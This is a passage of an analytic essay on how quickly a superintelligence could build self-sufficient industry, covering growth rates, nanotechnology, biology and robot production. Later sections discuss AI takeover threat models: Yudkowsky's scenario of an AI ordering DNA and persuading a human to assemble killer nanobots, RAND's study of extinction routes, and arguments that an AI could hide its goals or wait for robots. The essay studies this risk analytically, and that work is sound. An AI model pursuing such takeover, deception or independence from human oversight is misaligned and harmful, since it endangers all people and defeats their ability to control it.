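Oil is a bigger problem because people have already extracted about half of what is recoverable. Binder calculates that the rest would not be enough to build an economy five times as large with current methods. Coal would be enough, but burning that much would be disastrous for the climate. If oil and gas extraction needed five times as much equipment, growth would fall to 0.58.

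An economy could switch to electricity instead. At the costs expected for 2030, Binder calculates growth rates of 0.50 a year with nuclear power and 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of batteries, which correspond to doubling times of 1.4 and 1.5 years. A reader objected that four hours of storage can't keep factories running through the night, and Binder agreed, so the solar figure is too optimistic for a system that runs on solar power alone.

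A superintelligence starting in 1200 would have almost all the world's rich copper ore, coal and oil still in the ground, but nobody would have the drills, pumps and railways to extract and transport most of it.

### Faster methods, including some from 1947

Today's factories have offices, car parks and vehicle cabs that robots don't need. They also have expensive equipment designed to save labour and last for decades, which makes little sense when labour is cheap and the economy doubles every year. Later in the series, Binder lets production methods change to suit robots, and his central estimate becomes a growth rate between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling time of four to eight months.

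Some of the methods that allow the fastest growth are old. Binder calculated the growth rate for American tables going back to 1947, assuming free labour, and found that it has more than halved since then. Manufacturers spent those decades replacing workers with machines. In Binder's example, a 1947 steel mill employs fifty people and a modern one employs five, but the 1947 mill needs far less machinery. If robots are cheap, the old mill is the better investment. His fastest-growing economy therefore mixes methods from five different years and makes many heavy industrial goods in the oldest ways.

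Binder also calculated how long each industry's equipment takes to produce enough of that industry's output to replace itself, counting everything its suppliers use. The economy's growth rate can't exceed one divided by any of these times. Oil and gas extraction takes about 40 days and electricity generation 30, compared with 18 for iron and steel. If solar panels supplied all the power, electricity would take almost 19 months, which alone would limit growth to 0.64 a year. Energy limits growth more than any other sector, but even if it took no resources to produce, the maximum growth rate would rise only from 1.15 to 1.5 a year, because other sectors limit growth too.

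Much lighter panels could loosen that limit. Binder sketches a solar power system made from thin plastic film that lasts one year, and estimates that it could double in ten days to a month. The design depends on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale, and the estimate doesn't cover how quickly robots or chips could multiply.

*The Industrial Explosion*, by Davidson and Hadshar, reaches similar starting figures with cruder methods. In 2022, American factories produced about half as much value as their equipment and buildings were worth, which suggests a doubling time of two years, or roughly one year with better management. A $100,000 robot that does $240,000 of work a year would pay for itself in five months, but having to build new factories quickly would lengthen this to a year or two. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that the first doublings would take from about one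 year to a few years.

They expect growth to speed up after that, eventually to doublings in days or weeks. They estimate that the growth rate would double after every one to five doublings of the robot population, because costs in most industries fall as total production rises. If the rate doubled after every three, starting from one doubling a year, the first three doublings would take three years, the next three would take a year and a half, and so on. All the doublings together, however many there were, would take no more than six years. Nothing physical can grow without limit in six years, so the rule must fail at some point, but we can't work out when from past cost trends.

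### The chip objection

A reader of Binder's series thought the most advanced chips could be the main obstacle to annual doubling. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* gives one reason. Thousands of process steps interact in ways nobody fully understands, so even a perfect analyst would have to run real wafers to find out why chips fail.

Binder replied that chips are too small a part of total output to slow the economy's growth. In his fastest-growing economy, data centres account for 0.5% of output and all electronics for about 6%. If fabs take a long time to build, the economy can start more of them earlier. He was sceptical of the objection but had not studied it in detail. He conceded that the problem might be hidden inside one of his larger sectors. The reader was not convinced and suggested that chips might become the obstacle after the fourth doubling instead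 of the first.

I think the reader has the stronger argument about advanced chips. An industry's share of spending doesn't measure how hard it is to expand. Even with plenty of money and eager customers, ASML plans to raise its capacity for standard EUV machines by 30% a year, which would double it in a little over two and a half years. But not all robots need the newest chips, and fabs for older kinds don't need EUV machines. A shortage of advanced chips would probably slow the growth of AI more than that of steelmaking.

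*Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production* (Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt) finds that a shortage of skilled people limits how far AI chip manufacturing can grow in the next decade, but that a large expansion is still plausible. This limit applies mainly before full automation, and Binder assumes that AI has already replaced those people.

### Why economists expect much slower growth

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) examines whether AI could make the economy grow about ten times faster than it does now, and considers nine objections, including regulation, production bottlenecks and slow automation. Economists' forecasts are far lower. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists predicted that the American economy would grow by 2.5% a year. When asked to suppose that AI advanced rapidly, with robots doing every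 task in autonomous factories, they gave a median growth forecast of 3.5% for 2050, a rate that doubles the economy in 20 years. According to Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*, AI experts predicted 5.3%.

Binder argues that such forecasts implicitly assume full automation won't happen. This is only partly true of the survey, because its rapid scenario explicitly includes factories without workers. But even in that scenario, the respondents expected 55% of American adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, compared with 62% now, so they evidently imagined an economy that still relied on people for much of its work. They also gave the scenario only a 14% chance of being the closest match to the world of 2030.

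Part of the gap comes from measuring different things. Binder counts physical output, whereas gross domestic product (GDP) weights goods by their prices. As the economist Phil Trammell told Epoch AI, "real GDP is not a quantity". If machines become extremely cheap, making twice as many adds little to GDP. Services that people still want from other people, such as childcare, become relatively expensive and take up a growing share of spending. An economy could therefore double its steel and machinery every year while GDP grew much more slowly. This is unlikely to explain the whole difference between 3.5% and 59%.

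A few tasks that machines can't do could also hold back everything else. Binder answers that workers freed from other jobs could do them. If one task in 20 still needs humans, production can grow 20-fold before it runs short of people. That is 4.3 doublings, or a little over four years at one doubling a year. He expects AI to have learned the remaining tasks by then, which is a reasonable guess but can't be confirmed from an input-output table.

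Laws and slow adoption could also delay growth. Binder thinks that competition would eventually lead some country to allow it, and that others would have to follow. A user who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, commented that Binder's work shows such growth is possible but is very little evidence of how likely it is. That seems fair, because the calculation gives a maximum speed for an economy that has chosen to grow and has already automated its work.

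### Starting without the industries

Binder writes that his maximum rate applies to any economy using the same production methods, including one built from scratch. This is true in the long run, but it leaves out the time needed to set up the first example of each industry. In the two-industry economy, steelworks without a machine shop produce no machines, so the stock of machines shrinks as they wear out. Somebody has to build the first machine shop by hand. A superintelligence in 1200 would face the same problem with most of the 398 industries in Binder's table.

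Medieval methods use even less machinery than those of 1947, but they would not give faster growth without robots. Binder's old steel mills grow quickly only because robots do the work of the fifty employees. His mixed economy gets all its robots and computing from the industries of 2017, because no earlier economy could make them. In a medieval kingdom, every extra mill would need fifty more people.

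Suppose each tonne of machine tools needs one operator, which is about right for a large lathe. The superintelligence's first 12,500 workers could then operate at most 12,500 tonnes, even if none of them mined ore or cut wood. An industry that starts with 100 tonnes reaches this limit after seven doublings.

The time it takes to train machinists could limit growth earlier. If each machinist trains one apprentice for seven years, the number of machinists doubles every seven years at best. Training three at a time would quadruple the number in seven years, so it would double every three and a half. A superintelligence that teaches well might shorten this further, but having more beginners would waste more metal.

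Fuel from woodland can't keep doubling either. The region's 3,000 tonnes of iron a year already need 34,000 hectares of coppice. After four doublings, the coppice would have to cover more land than all the region's grain fields. *Explosive growth from substitution* describes research by Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), which attributes much of Britain's growth during the Industrial Revolution to the economy's falling dependence on land. A region with coal could make the same change, but only after building the mines and pumps.

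### Twenty-three doublings

The number of doublings needed to grow from a mass M₀ to a mass M is

n = log₂(M/M₀)

An industrial base that starts with 100 tonnes of machines has to double about 23 times to reach a billion tonnes, which is on the scale of the modern world's industry. This would take about 23 years if it doubled every year, but more than 300 years if it doubled every 14 years, as an economy growing by 5% a year does.

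Self-sufficiency needs far less than a billion tonnes. The steel in Intel's Fab 42 weighs about 41,000 tonnes, so 100,000 tonnes seems a generous allowance for a small fab and the industries that supply it. Reaching that takes ten doublings. The table compares Binder's rates with some historical ones:

| Pace | Doubling time | 100 t to 100,000 t | 100 t to a billion t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder, before consumption | 1.2 years | 12 years | 28 years |
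| Binder, with consumption | 2.2 years | 22 years | 51 years |
| Soviet steel output, 1928–1940 | about 6 years | 60 years | 140 years |
| British raw iron output, 1788–1850 | about 12 years | 120 years | 280 years |
| Whole economy growing 5% a year | 14 years | 140 years | over 300 years |

Britain is the closest match to a pre-industrial start, because it had no more advanced country to buy machines from. But it also had to invent the methods, which a superintelligence would already know. The Soviet Union could use existing methods, but it bought many of its machines abroad.

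The earlier estimates put a workshop as good as Clement's 15 to 25 years after the first trial furnace, and replacement chips 55 to 90 years after it. If industry grows from 100 tonnes to 100,000 in between, it has to double every four to six and a half years. That is at least as fast as Soviet steel grew, and this industry would have no foreign suppliers, so the estimates are probably optimistic.

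Binder's rates begin to apply after that, though perhaps not immediately. The first replacement chips would resemble those of 2000. A crude estimate based on transistors and clock rate is that they would draw about seven kilowatts for each worker they replaced, compared with about a tenth of a kilowatt for a modern server. Robots run by such chips would need many more power stations until the chips improved.

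If that problem is manageable, the remaining 13 doublings take 16 years at 1.2 years each, or 29 years at 2.2. Getting from the first trial furnace to a billion tonnes then takes roughly 70 to 120 years. Halving the time to the first replacement chips would save 28 to 45 years, compared with 8 to 15 from doubling Binder's growth rate.

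## Biological and molecular shortcuts

Most of those 70 to 120 years go into building mines, furnaces and fabs, but living things need none of them. A tree builds itself from air, water, sunlight and a little soil, then makes seeds. A superintelligence might therefore try to build with living things, or with artificial machines as small as those inside cells.

### Drexler's proposal

Molecular manufacturing is a proposed way to build objects by placing atoms or molecules exactly where they are wanted. In *Molecular engineering*, the engineer Eric Drexler (1981) set out a path to it that starts from biology. Cells already contain motors, load-bearing tubes, and ribosomes that build proteins from genetic instructions. Engineers would first learn to design new proteins, then make protein machines that hold molecules in position while they react. They would use these machines to build tougher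 ones that contain no protein and can work without water.

In 1981 nobody could predict how a natural protein folds, but Drexler argued that engineers need only some proteins that fold predictably. Each link in a protein chain is one of 20 amino acids, so a chain of 1,000 links has 20¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10¹³⁰⁰, possible sequences. If only one in 10⁷⁰⁰ folded predictably, engineers would still have 10⁶⁰⁰ to choose from. Drexler also argued that the machines he proposed could be possible even though life doesn't use them, since the opposite reasoning would rule out the wheel. Evolution has to reach every design in small steps, so it can miss some that would work.

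Molecular-scale machines could copy themselves much faster than large ones. In his 1986 book, quoted by Freitas and Merkle, Drexler imagines a replicator of a billion atoms that places a million atoms a second. It would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, so one would become 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, in ten hours. A billion carbon atoms weigh 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ grams, so the population would weigh a tonne after about 65 doublings, or 18 hours, if the chemicals and energy lasted.

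*Contra EY* quotes a takeover scenario that Eliezer Yudkowsky based on this idea. An AI emails DNA sequences to companies that make DNA and proteins to order, then persuades someone to mix the proteins. The proteins form a tiny factory, which builds "diamondoid bacteria", microscopic machines made of something like diamond. These multiply using sunlight and elements from the air, spread around the world and kill everyone. Such machines would need no vitamin parts, since carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen are everywhere. But the plan starts with an order to a modern company, which a pre-industrial world would not have.

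### Fat fingers and a short list

In *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, published in Scientific American in 2001, the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley said such machines would never appear. He argued that a machine would need several fingers to control the atoms in a reaction. Because the fingers would also be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit into the space, and the atoms they handled would stick to them.

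*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced an exchange of letters between the two men. Drexler wrote that he had never proposed mechanical fingers that grip single atoms. His machines would press a whole reactive molecule against a chosen spot, and bonds to neighbouring atoms would keep the rest of the molecule in place. Smalley replied that such precise chemistry needs something like an enzyme, a protein that speeds up a particular reaction. Enzymes work in water, he wrote, and water-based life cannot make steel or a silicon crystal. Drexler answered that his factories would use conveyors and positioning arms, not enzymes. Smalley finally argued that pushing two molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction, and that the reactions that work reliably would make "a very, very short list".

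Drexler had the stronger argument about water, because chemists make many substances in other liquids or in a vacuum. Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* quotes him as saying in 2004 that no scientist had been willing to endorse that part of Smalley's case. The short list is a more serious objection, because only experiments can lengthen it.

In *A Matter of Size* (2006), the National Research Council found no fundamental physical barrier to patterning surfaces atom by atom, but it warned that the chance of a fatal mistake grows with the number of parts. Chipmakers face the same problem with yield. With one error per million steps, a machine of a billion atoms would contain about 1,000 errors. Drexler noted in 1981 that some cells copy DNA with about one error in 10¹¹. At that rate, 99% of such machines would have no errors. Cells achieve this by checking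 and correcting their work, so an artificial machine would need some way to do the same.

### The experiments so far

Freitas and Merkle helped found the Nanofactory Collaboration, which proposed a desktop factory that would use electricity and natural gas or acetylene to make diamond-like objects. Its members hoped to sell such factories by 2030. In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023), titotal reviewed the group's results, which came mostly from simulations. One simulated tool was meant to place a pair of carbon atoms on diamond. A tool this small has to bond to the atoms it carries and then break the bond, which titotal compares to gluing your hand to a brick, gluing the brick to a wall and tearing your hand away. In one set of simulations, the carbon came away with the tool four times out of five instead of staying on the diamond. A later study reported success every time, which titotal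 doubted.

Only one laboratory team, Philip Moriarty's group at the University of Nottingham, joined the project. The group spent ten months on diamond, got a few blurry images of its surface and switched to silicon, which is much easier to prepare. titotal judged the field "fairly dead" and guessed that molecular nanotechnology was at least 60 years away at the current pace, if it was possible at all.

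That verdict is now partly out of date. Researchers at CBN Nano Technologies, working with Freitas and Merkle, have reversed the usual arrangement of a scanning tunnelling microscope, which senses single atoms through a tiny current between a surface and a sharp probe. They put tool molecules on the surface and the workpiece on the probe. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2025) shows the removal of one chosen hydrogen atom.

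*Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026) describes how the method adds carbon. A voltage strips a protective iodine atom from a tool molecule, exposing a reactive pair of carbon atoms. The probe moves closer until the pair bonds to a silicon atom of the workpiece on the probe, then pulls back. If the bond to the tool breaks first, the carbon stays on the workpiece. If the bond to the silicon breaks first, the workpiece is unchanged. Sometimes the tool pulls out a silicon atom instead. According to the overview *Mechanosynthesis*, the team has also joined carbon atoms to one another by repeating such steps.

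These results add several reactions to Smalley's list, and none of them needs water. But they are very far from factory production. If each transfer took one minute, placing a billion atoms two at a time would take about 950 years. The other recent advance with diamond does not control single atoms. Fu, Nakamuro and Nakamura (2025) fired electrons at a small cage-shaped hydrocarbon, turning it into tiny diamonds within tens of seconds (*Rapid, low-temperature nanodiamond formation by electron-beam activation of adamantane C–H bonds*).

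Protein design has come much further. In 2003 David Baker's laboratory made a protein with a fold unknown in nature, and he shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for such work. *Contra EY* objected in 2022 that AlphaFold could not handle groups of proteins or the small molecules that bind to them, but the 2024 version predicts both. *MNT Weekly Delta* (2026) reports a new company based on small designed proteins and design rules that help DNA fold into chosen shapes faster and with fewer failures. Drexler's first step has therefore largely happened, but the next has barely begun. A British team has built a molecular arm that moves a cargo molecule between two places when the acidity changes, but nobody has made a protein machine that builds non-protein machines.

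### How far calculation could go

Even a superintelligence would struggle to calculate a design that works at the first attempt. The equations of quantum physics are known, but titotal stresses that nobody can solve them exactly for most real materials. Describing N electrons on a grid with K points in each direction takes K³ᴺ numbers. The smallest unit of table salt has 28 electrons, so even a coarse grid with K = 10 requires 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

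Physicists use approximations instead. The computing time for a common fast method grows with the cube of the number of electrons, and the time for a more accurate method grows with the fourth power. Going from 100 electrons to 1,000 would therefore lengthen a one-minute calculation with the fast method to about 17 hours, and a 100-minute calculation with the more accurate method to nearly two years. A superintelligence would probably find better approximations, but it would need experiments to learn where they fail.

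Daniel Kokotajlo replied to titotal that the real question was whether a million superintelligences could develop nanotechnology in a few years. He guessed a 50% chance of some very powerful kind of nanofactory, but only about 5% that it would be made of diamond-like material. titotal also thought that something more impressive than bacteria was very likely possible, but expected the laboratory work to take longer than a few years. People in a laboratory work at human speed, and somebody has to build an automated one. Kokotajlo thought an obedient nation could build one in a couple of years at most.

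Both men imagined a nation with modern suppliers, but the base case has no laboratories and at most 125 copies of the superintelligence.

### What living things can do

Using existing organisms avoids the problem of building the first replicator. The gut bacterium *E. coli* can double in 20 minutes when it has plenty of food. Organisms also repair themselves and need no supply chain beyond food, water and air. But food soon limits their growth. *gardening machines* calculates that, given unlimited milk, yoghurt bacteria doubling every four hours would fill the observable universe in under two months.

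Crops capture little of the sunlight that falls on them. A hectare that produces ten tonnes of dry crop a year stores energy at an average rate of about 5.4 kilowatts. The superintelligence's solar panels produce about 400 kilowatts per hectare, more than 70 times as much.

Heat is another limit. The blogger bhauth argues in *grey goo is unlikely* (2023) that enzymes have to bend to grip other molecules, so some of the bonds that hold them in shape must be weak, and heat breaks them. Some organisms grow at 100 °C, but bhauth thinks 200 °C is impossible, so nothing like an enzyme could work in an iron furnace. Microscopic metal parts would also corrode quickly in air or water. A reader answered that biology could do the growing while other molecular machines made computers and anything else that cells can't. This division of labour is sensible, but somebody would still have to develop the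 other machines.

Brains are an exception to the rule that biology can't make computers. A human brain grows from food and oxygen and runs on about 20 watts. If a superintelligence could run on living tissue, it would not need a fab. But neurons are far slower than transistors, so it would lose much of its speed. Nobody knows how to transfer a trained AI model into neurons, and finding out would take advanced laboratory work.

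### A workforce of insects

One LessWrong user suggested using fast-breeding organisms as the first workforce. Small creatures like fruit flies would multiply, then merge through something like metamorphosis into large "biorobots" that could build mines and factories.

Breeding fruit flies on a large scale is plausible because their total mass can double every one to three days in good conditions. One gram of flies would grow to 1,000 tonnes, the weight of about 16,000 people, after 30 doublings, or one to three months. If each kilogram of flies needs two kilograms of grain, this would take 2,000 tonnes of grain, enough to feed 8,000 people for a year. Seven more doublings would use as much grain as the region's million people eat in a year.

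Turning the flies into workers is the hard part. Metamorphosis rebuilds the body of a single insect, following genetic instructions that evolved for that purpose. A superintelligence would have to write new instructions for merging thousands of insects into an animal for which no genome exists. It would also have to control the result, and nobody has found a way to program a fly's brain.

Training ordinary animals avoids the genetic work but is slow. A rat population can double in about six weeks, but trainers need around nine months to teach one rat to sniff out landmines. A medieval region already has a self-reproducing workforce of oxen and horses, but these animals still need people to lead them.

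### The laboratory that has to come first

To design new organisms or molecular machines, the superintelligence would need very pure chemicals, cold storage, powerful microscopes and a way to make DNA. Pre-industrial techniques could meet some of these needs, at least in part. Ice mixed with salt reaches about −21 °C, cold enough to store many biological samples, and people in Persia and China already stored winter ice. A glassworker could make a simple microscope that shows bacteria.

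DNA synthesis is much harder. Machines build a strand one letter at a time, and if each addition works 99% of the time, only 37% of strands reach 100 letters intact and 0.004% reach 1,000. Manufacturers therefore make short pieces and join them. Traces of water spoil the usual chemistry, so the solvents must be extremely dry. Modern suppliers get many of the ingredients from petrochemical plants. The phosphorus comes from electric furnaces, and processing it takes chlorine, which factories make by passing a current through salt water. These steps require generators, carbon electrodes and corrosion-resistant vessels, much like the equipment for purifying silicon.

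Building a microscope that shows single molecules requires the same industries. The wavelength of light limits an ordinary microscope much as it limits a chip-printing machine. With green light and a very good lens, the microscope can separate details down to about 200 nanometres, but a DNA strand is two nanometres wide. The microscope in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* can sense single atoms, but it works in an ultra-high vacuum at 4 kelvin (−269 °C). The vacuum requires airtight steel chambers and several kinds of pump. Reaching that temperature normally takes liquid helium, which nobody made before 1908. To get it, workers would have to drill for natural gas, separate out the helium, and compress and cool it in stages with precisely machined equipment.

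A superintelligence would therefore have to build much of the industrial chain before it could start on the biological shortcut. A reasonable guess is that it could make useful lengths of DNA around the time it had pure silicon, 30 to 45 years after the first trial furnace. Biology might then shorten the remaining 25 to 45 years before the first replacement chips.

### Breeding and brewing

Selective breeding and fermentation need no such laboratory, so the superintelligence could begin both in its first year. Breeders estimate their progress per generation as

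R = h² × S

where S is how far the chosen parents exceed the average and h² is the share of that advantage that their offspring inherit. Suppose a crop averages 5% oil, the chosen plants average 6%, and h² is 0.3. The oil content rises by 0.3 percentage points a year, so reaching 8% takes ten years. Real progress can be slower. Breeders in Illinois began selecting maize for oil in 1896 and needed about 100 generations to get from roughly 5% to 20%. Breeding also works only with what a species already has, whereas biotechnology can insert new genes, as *Looking Forward* explains.

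Fermentation gives useful results sooner, and people in 1200 already used it to make alcohol and vinegar. During the First World War, the chemist Chaim Weizmann used bacteria to turn grain into acetone and butanol, two solvents otherwise obtained from wood or other sources. A superintelligence would know which bacteria to look for, though its workers would have to find them in local soil and keep other microbes out of the vats. A tonne of acetone would take roughly ten tonnes of grain, enough to feed 40 people for a year, and would last a small chip workshop a long time.

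## The same limits inside today's economy

An AI that started in 2026 could order acetone online instead of brewing it from grain, and it could order steel too. The world's steelworks take about eleven minutes to make as much steel as Intel's Fab 42 contains, which would take the medieval region's blast furnaces nearly 14 years.

| Limit | Pre-industrial start | Start in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
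| Food | three-quarters of people farm | about a quarter of workers farm | removed |
| Fuel, metal, machine tools | 15–25 years to a good workshop | on sale | removed |
| Messages | days or months | under a second | removed |
| Pure materials | 30–45 years to pure silicon | on sale, often from few suppliers | weakened |
| Failing chips | no replacements for 55–90 years | replacements on sale | weakened |
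| Experiments | craftsmen's workshops | modern laboratories, but trials still take time | weakened |
| Making chips | no fabs | few advanced fabs, all needing specialists | still binding without people |
| Hands | 12,500 workers at first | billions of people, few useful robots | still binding without people |

Steel is for sale only because miners, drivers and steelworkers go to work. If they all disappeared, the AI would have their machines but almost nobody to run them, and most of the limits in the table would return.

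### If everyone died at once

In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would be at least as deadly as every human dropping dead in the same second. Jeffrey Heninger replied on the AI Impacts blog that an AI that killed everyone at once in a society like today's would probably doom itself too, and he called such an attack a potential murder-suicide. People run the power stations, replace broken parts and make the replacements, including new GPUs.

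Heninger considered several ways an AI could stop depending on human specialists. It might learn to do all their jobs itself, but its future would then depend on skills it had never tested. It could test them first by running its own fab and power grid, but people would notice that much more easily than an AI lying about its goals. It could also persuade or force the specialists to keep working until it had learned their jobs. Heninger thought this would be harder than winning over a small, chosen group, because the specialists live in many countries.

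The argument assumes that the AI has long-term goals and must survive to pursue them. Heninger accepted that an AI without such goals might not care about survival, but such an AI would also have less reason to kill everyone.

One reader objected that Heninger hadn't tried to solve the problem from the AI's side and had therefore missed some obvious partial solutions. The simplest is to wait until the AI has built its own industry, since an AI clever enough to kill everyone would presumably see that it needed people until then. It could also keep some people working, perhaps for generations.

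A third possibility is to live off what people leave behind, as Steven Byrnes suggested with his salvaging robots. If 1% of stored chips failed each year, half would still work after 69 years, so the AI would have decades to rebuild a fab. Robots are a bigger problem because they wear out much sooner and need repairs. One participant in these debates guessed that even an AI with 10,000 robots would struggle to survive for more than a few years. Another replied that so many robots were unlikely to all break beyond repair, with a whole planet's equipment available to fix them.

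Heninger seems right about an AI that attacked in 2026, when no robots can run a power grid and repair one another. His argument is much less reassuring about an AI willing to wait.

### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

In 2025 three researchers at RAND, an American think tank, tested the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. Michael Vermeer, who led the project, described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

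The team concluded that even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads, some people would probably survive. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and the species could eventually recover from a few thousand. A combination of diseases might kill nearly everyone it reached, but the AI would still have to find the communities that had isolated themselves. The team considered heating the planet the most certain method. A few hundred million tonnes of very strong greenhouse gases, less than the weight of plastic people make each year, could leave nowhere on Earth habitable, but the AI would have to get them made without anyone stopping it.

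Vermeer's team concluded that, to succeed by any of these routes, an AI would have to aim at extinction, control the relevant physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding its purpose, and keep running without human maintainers. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) describes the report's example of drones that spray a virus over cities. Once enough people had died, the infrastructure the AI relied on would almost certainly shut down while there were still survivors to find.

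This strengthens Heninger's point. He argued that an AI would not last long after killing everyone, and the RAND researchers doubted that it would last long enough to finish killing them. The three routes are a small sample of what a superintelligence might think of, but any method that takes months would run into the same problem. A method that killed everyone within hours would avoid it, but the AI would then face the problem Heninger described.

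### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

AIs can depend on people to different degrees, and Ajeya Cotra has proposed a way to measure this. She points out that whether AIs could keep copying themselves without people depends on which jobs people have handed over as well as on what the AIs can do. An AI that knew how to run a power station would still need people if it had no robots there. Cotra expects AI companies, fabs and equipment makers to automate as fast as they can, so she thinks regulation and habit will delay the change by no more than a couple of years.

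Her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, later added three thresholds for any sector of the economy. Let h be the share of output the sector would lose without its people, and m the share it would lose without its machines (for AI research, its AIs).

| Threshold | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | h < 100% | machines alone can produce something |
| Parity | m > h | losing the machines would hurt more than losing the people |
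| Supremacy | h < 0 | output would rise if the people left |

In farming, h is 100%, while m is probably well over 90%. No tractor or plough runs a farm by itself, so h is the same as it was in the year 1000. The two can add up to more than 100% because the same output can depend on both people and machines. In chess, machines have reached supremacy, because a human partner no longer helps a computer win.

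Cotra applies the scale to AI research and to AI production, which covers everything from power plants to fabs and the factories that equip them. She thought AI research was already close to adequacy and would reach it within a couple of years. She expected parity about two years later and supremacy up to a year after that. AIs at that level would learn physical skills from far less data, so automating production would mostly mean deploying AI in enough places and building enough robots.

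*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives Cotra's median dates as early 2030 for parity in research and mid-2032 for parity in production. The post's author expects both later, in early 2031 and late 2034, although the second date also covers the ability to win wars.

Adequacy in production comes close to self-sufficiency, but it could be a very poor kind of survival. If machines are produced at a steady rate P and each lasts L years, the number in use settles at

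S = P × L

Suppose that everyone were dead, robots could run the fabs at 1% of their normal output, and chips lasted six years. The stock of working chips would shrink to 0.06 years of normal production, or about three weeks' worth. An AI that wanted to keep most of its copies running would have to wait until its robots could run the fabs at far more than 1% of normal output.

### Ten years or fifty

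In January 2026 Cotra wrote that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten. In Collier's interview, Timothy Lee put the chance of it happening within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate was 50 years, and he saw a 10–20% chance that it would never happen.

Lee's main reason is that machines spread slowly even after they work. Six years earlier he had written about Starship, whose delivery robots are simple boxes on wheels that carry lunch across a university campus at four miles an hour. They seemed ready to appear everywhere, and the hardware needed no major breakthrough. The company has grown a lot, but its robots are still not everywhere. Waymo's self-driving software handled 99% of situations correctly about ten years ago, but it was very hard to predict how long the remaining errors would take to fix. Lee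 expects that going from a humanoid robot with all the necessary abilities to a hundred million or a billion cheap, reliable ones will take 10 to 20 years.

He also thinks today's robots are much worse than people at handling objects. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick something up without crushing it. Hands also heal, and a human body can work for decades. A robot that had to go back to the factory every week to replace a worn-out motor would not be worth buying.

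The same formula shows how much durability matters. If factories make ten million robots a year and each lasts a week, only about 190,000 are working at any time. If each lasts ten years, the number eventually reaches 100 million.

Cotra thinks that robots are limited more by their intelligence than by their bodies. If she is right, better AI would make many existing robot designs useful fairly suddenly. She also thinks a superintelligence might develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves, which would let it do without ordinary robots. Lee expects such a discovery to take much longer, so their forecasts differ partly for reasons unrelated to robots.

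They largely agree on what to watch. Lee would look at how many humanoid robots companies make, and at the robots' abilities, cost and ease of repair. A rapid rise in production would make him think he was wrong, even if the robots had poor hands, because people could redesign other machines with bigger knobs. If robotics advanced quickly but few robots were humanoid, he would conclude that specialised machines still needed people for the last few per cent of each job.

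Cotra would count specialised machines as progress too, if they took over more of the work in fabs and power plants. She would like a chart of how good robot hands are getting, and would move her forecast to a later date if general-purpose robotics stagnated. Most of all, she wants someone to work out how many people could die today without affecting the AIs. She guesses that AI currently needs tens of millions of people.

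Lee's examples are good evidence about how fast ordinary companies spread a new machine, but weaker evidence about a superintelligence. A superintelligence could diagnose the elbow motor's failures much faster than Starship's engineers could, but it would still have to run the new motor for years to prove that it lasts that long.

### How many robots there are

Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI, estimated the world's robot production in 2025:

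| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Drones | about 16 million | about 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | about 3.5 years |

They warned against drawing strong conclusions from the humanoid trend, because it started from almost nothing and most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing.

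The trend has continued so far. According to Counterpoint Research figures reported in Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026), manufacturers shipped more than 38,000 humanoids in the first nine months of 2026. They shipped more than 16,000 of them in the third quarter, as many as Epoch AI estimates for the whole of 2025. Other counts differ. For the first half of the year, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists estimates of 19,100 and 22,000 worldwide, and a Chinese industry group's claim of more than 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. Chinese makers had more than 97% of the market, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026).

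Shipments are weak evidence of usefulness. Yu (2026), in *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground*, reports that industrial use is growing, but Li (2026), in *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1*, writes that the robots have not yet been shown to work reliably and cheaply enough to justify making so many. Lee raised the same doubt.

The part most likely to run short is the precision reducer, a set of gears between a motor and a joint. Motors spin fast but with little turning force, and a reducer trades speed for force so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them. In Denain and Rivière's typical design, six are planetary reducers, used in joints that carry a lot of weight, such as the hips. The world makes about three million of that type a year, enough for

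3,000,000/6 = 500,000 humanoids a year

if no other industry bought any. Another type, common in elbows, gives the same ceiling. Robots with very dexterous hands would need several times as many reducers, so the ceiling for them would be lower.

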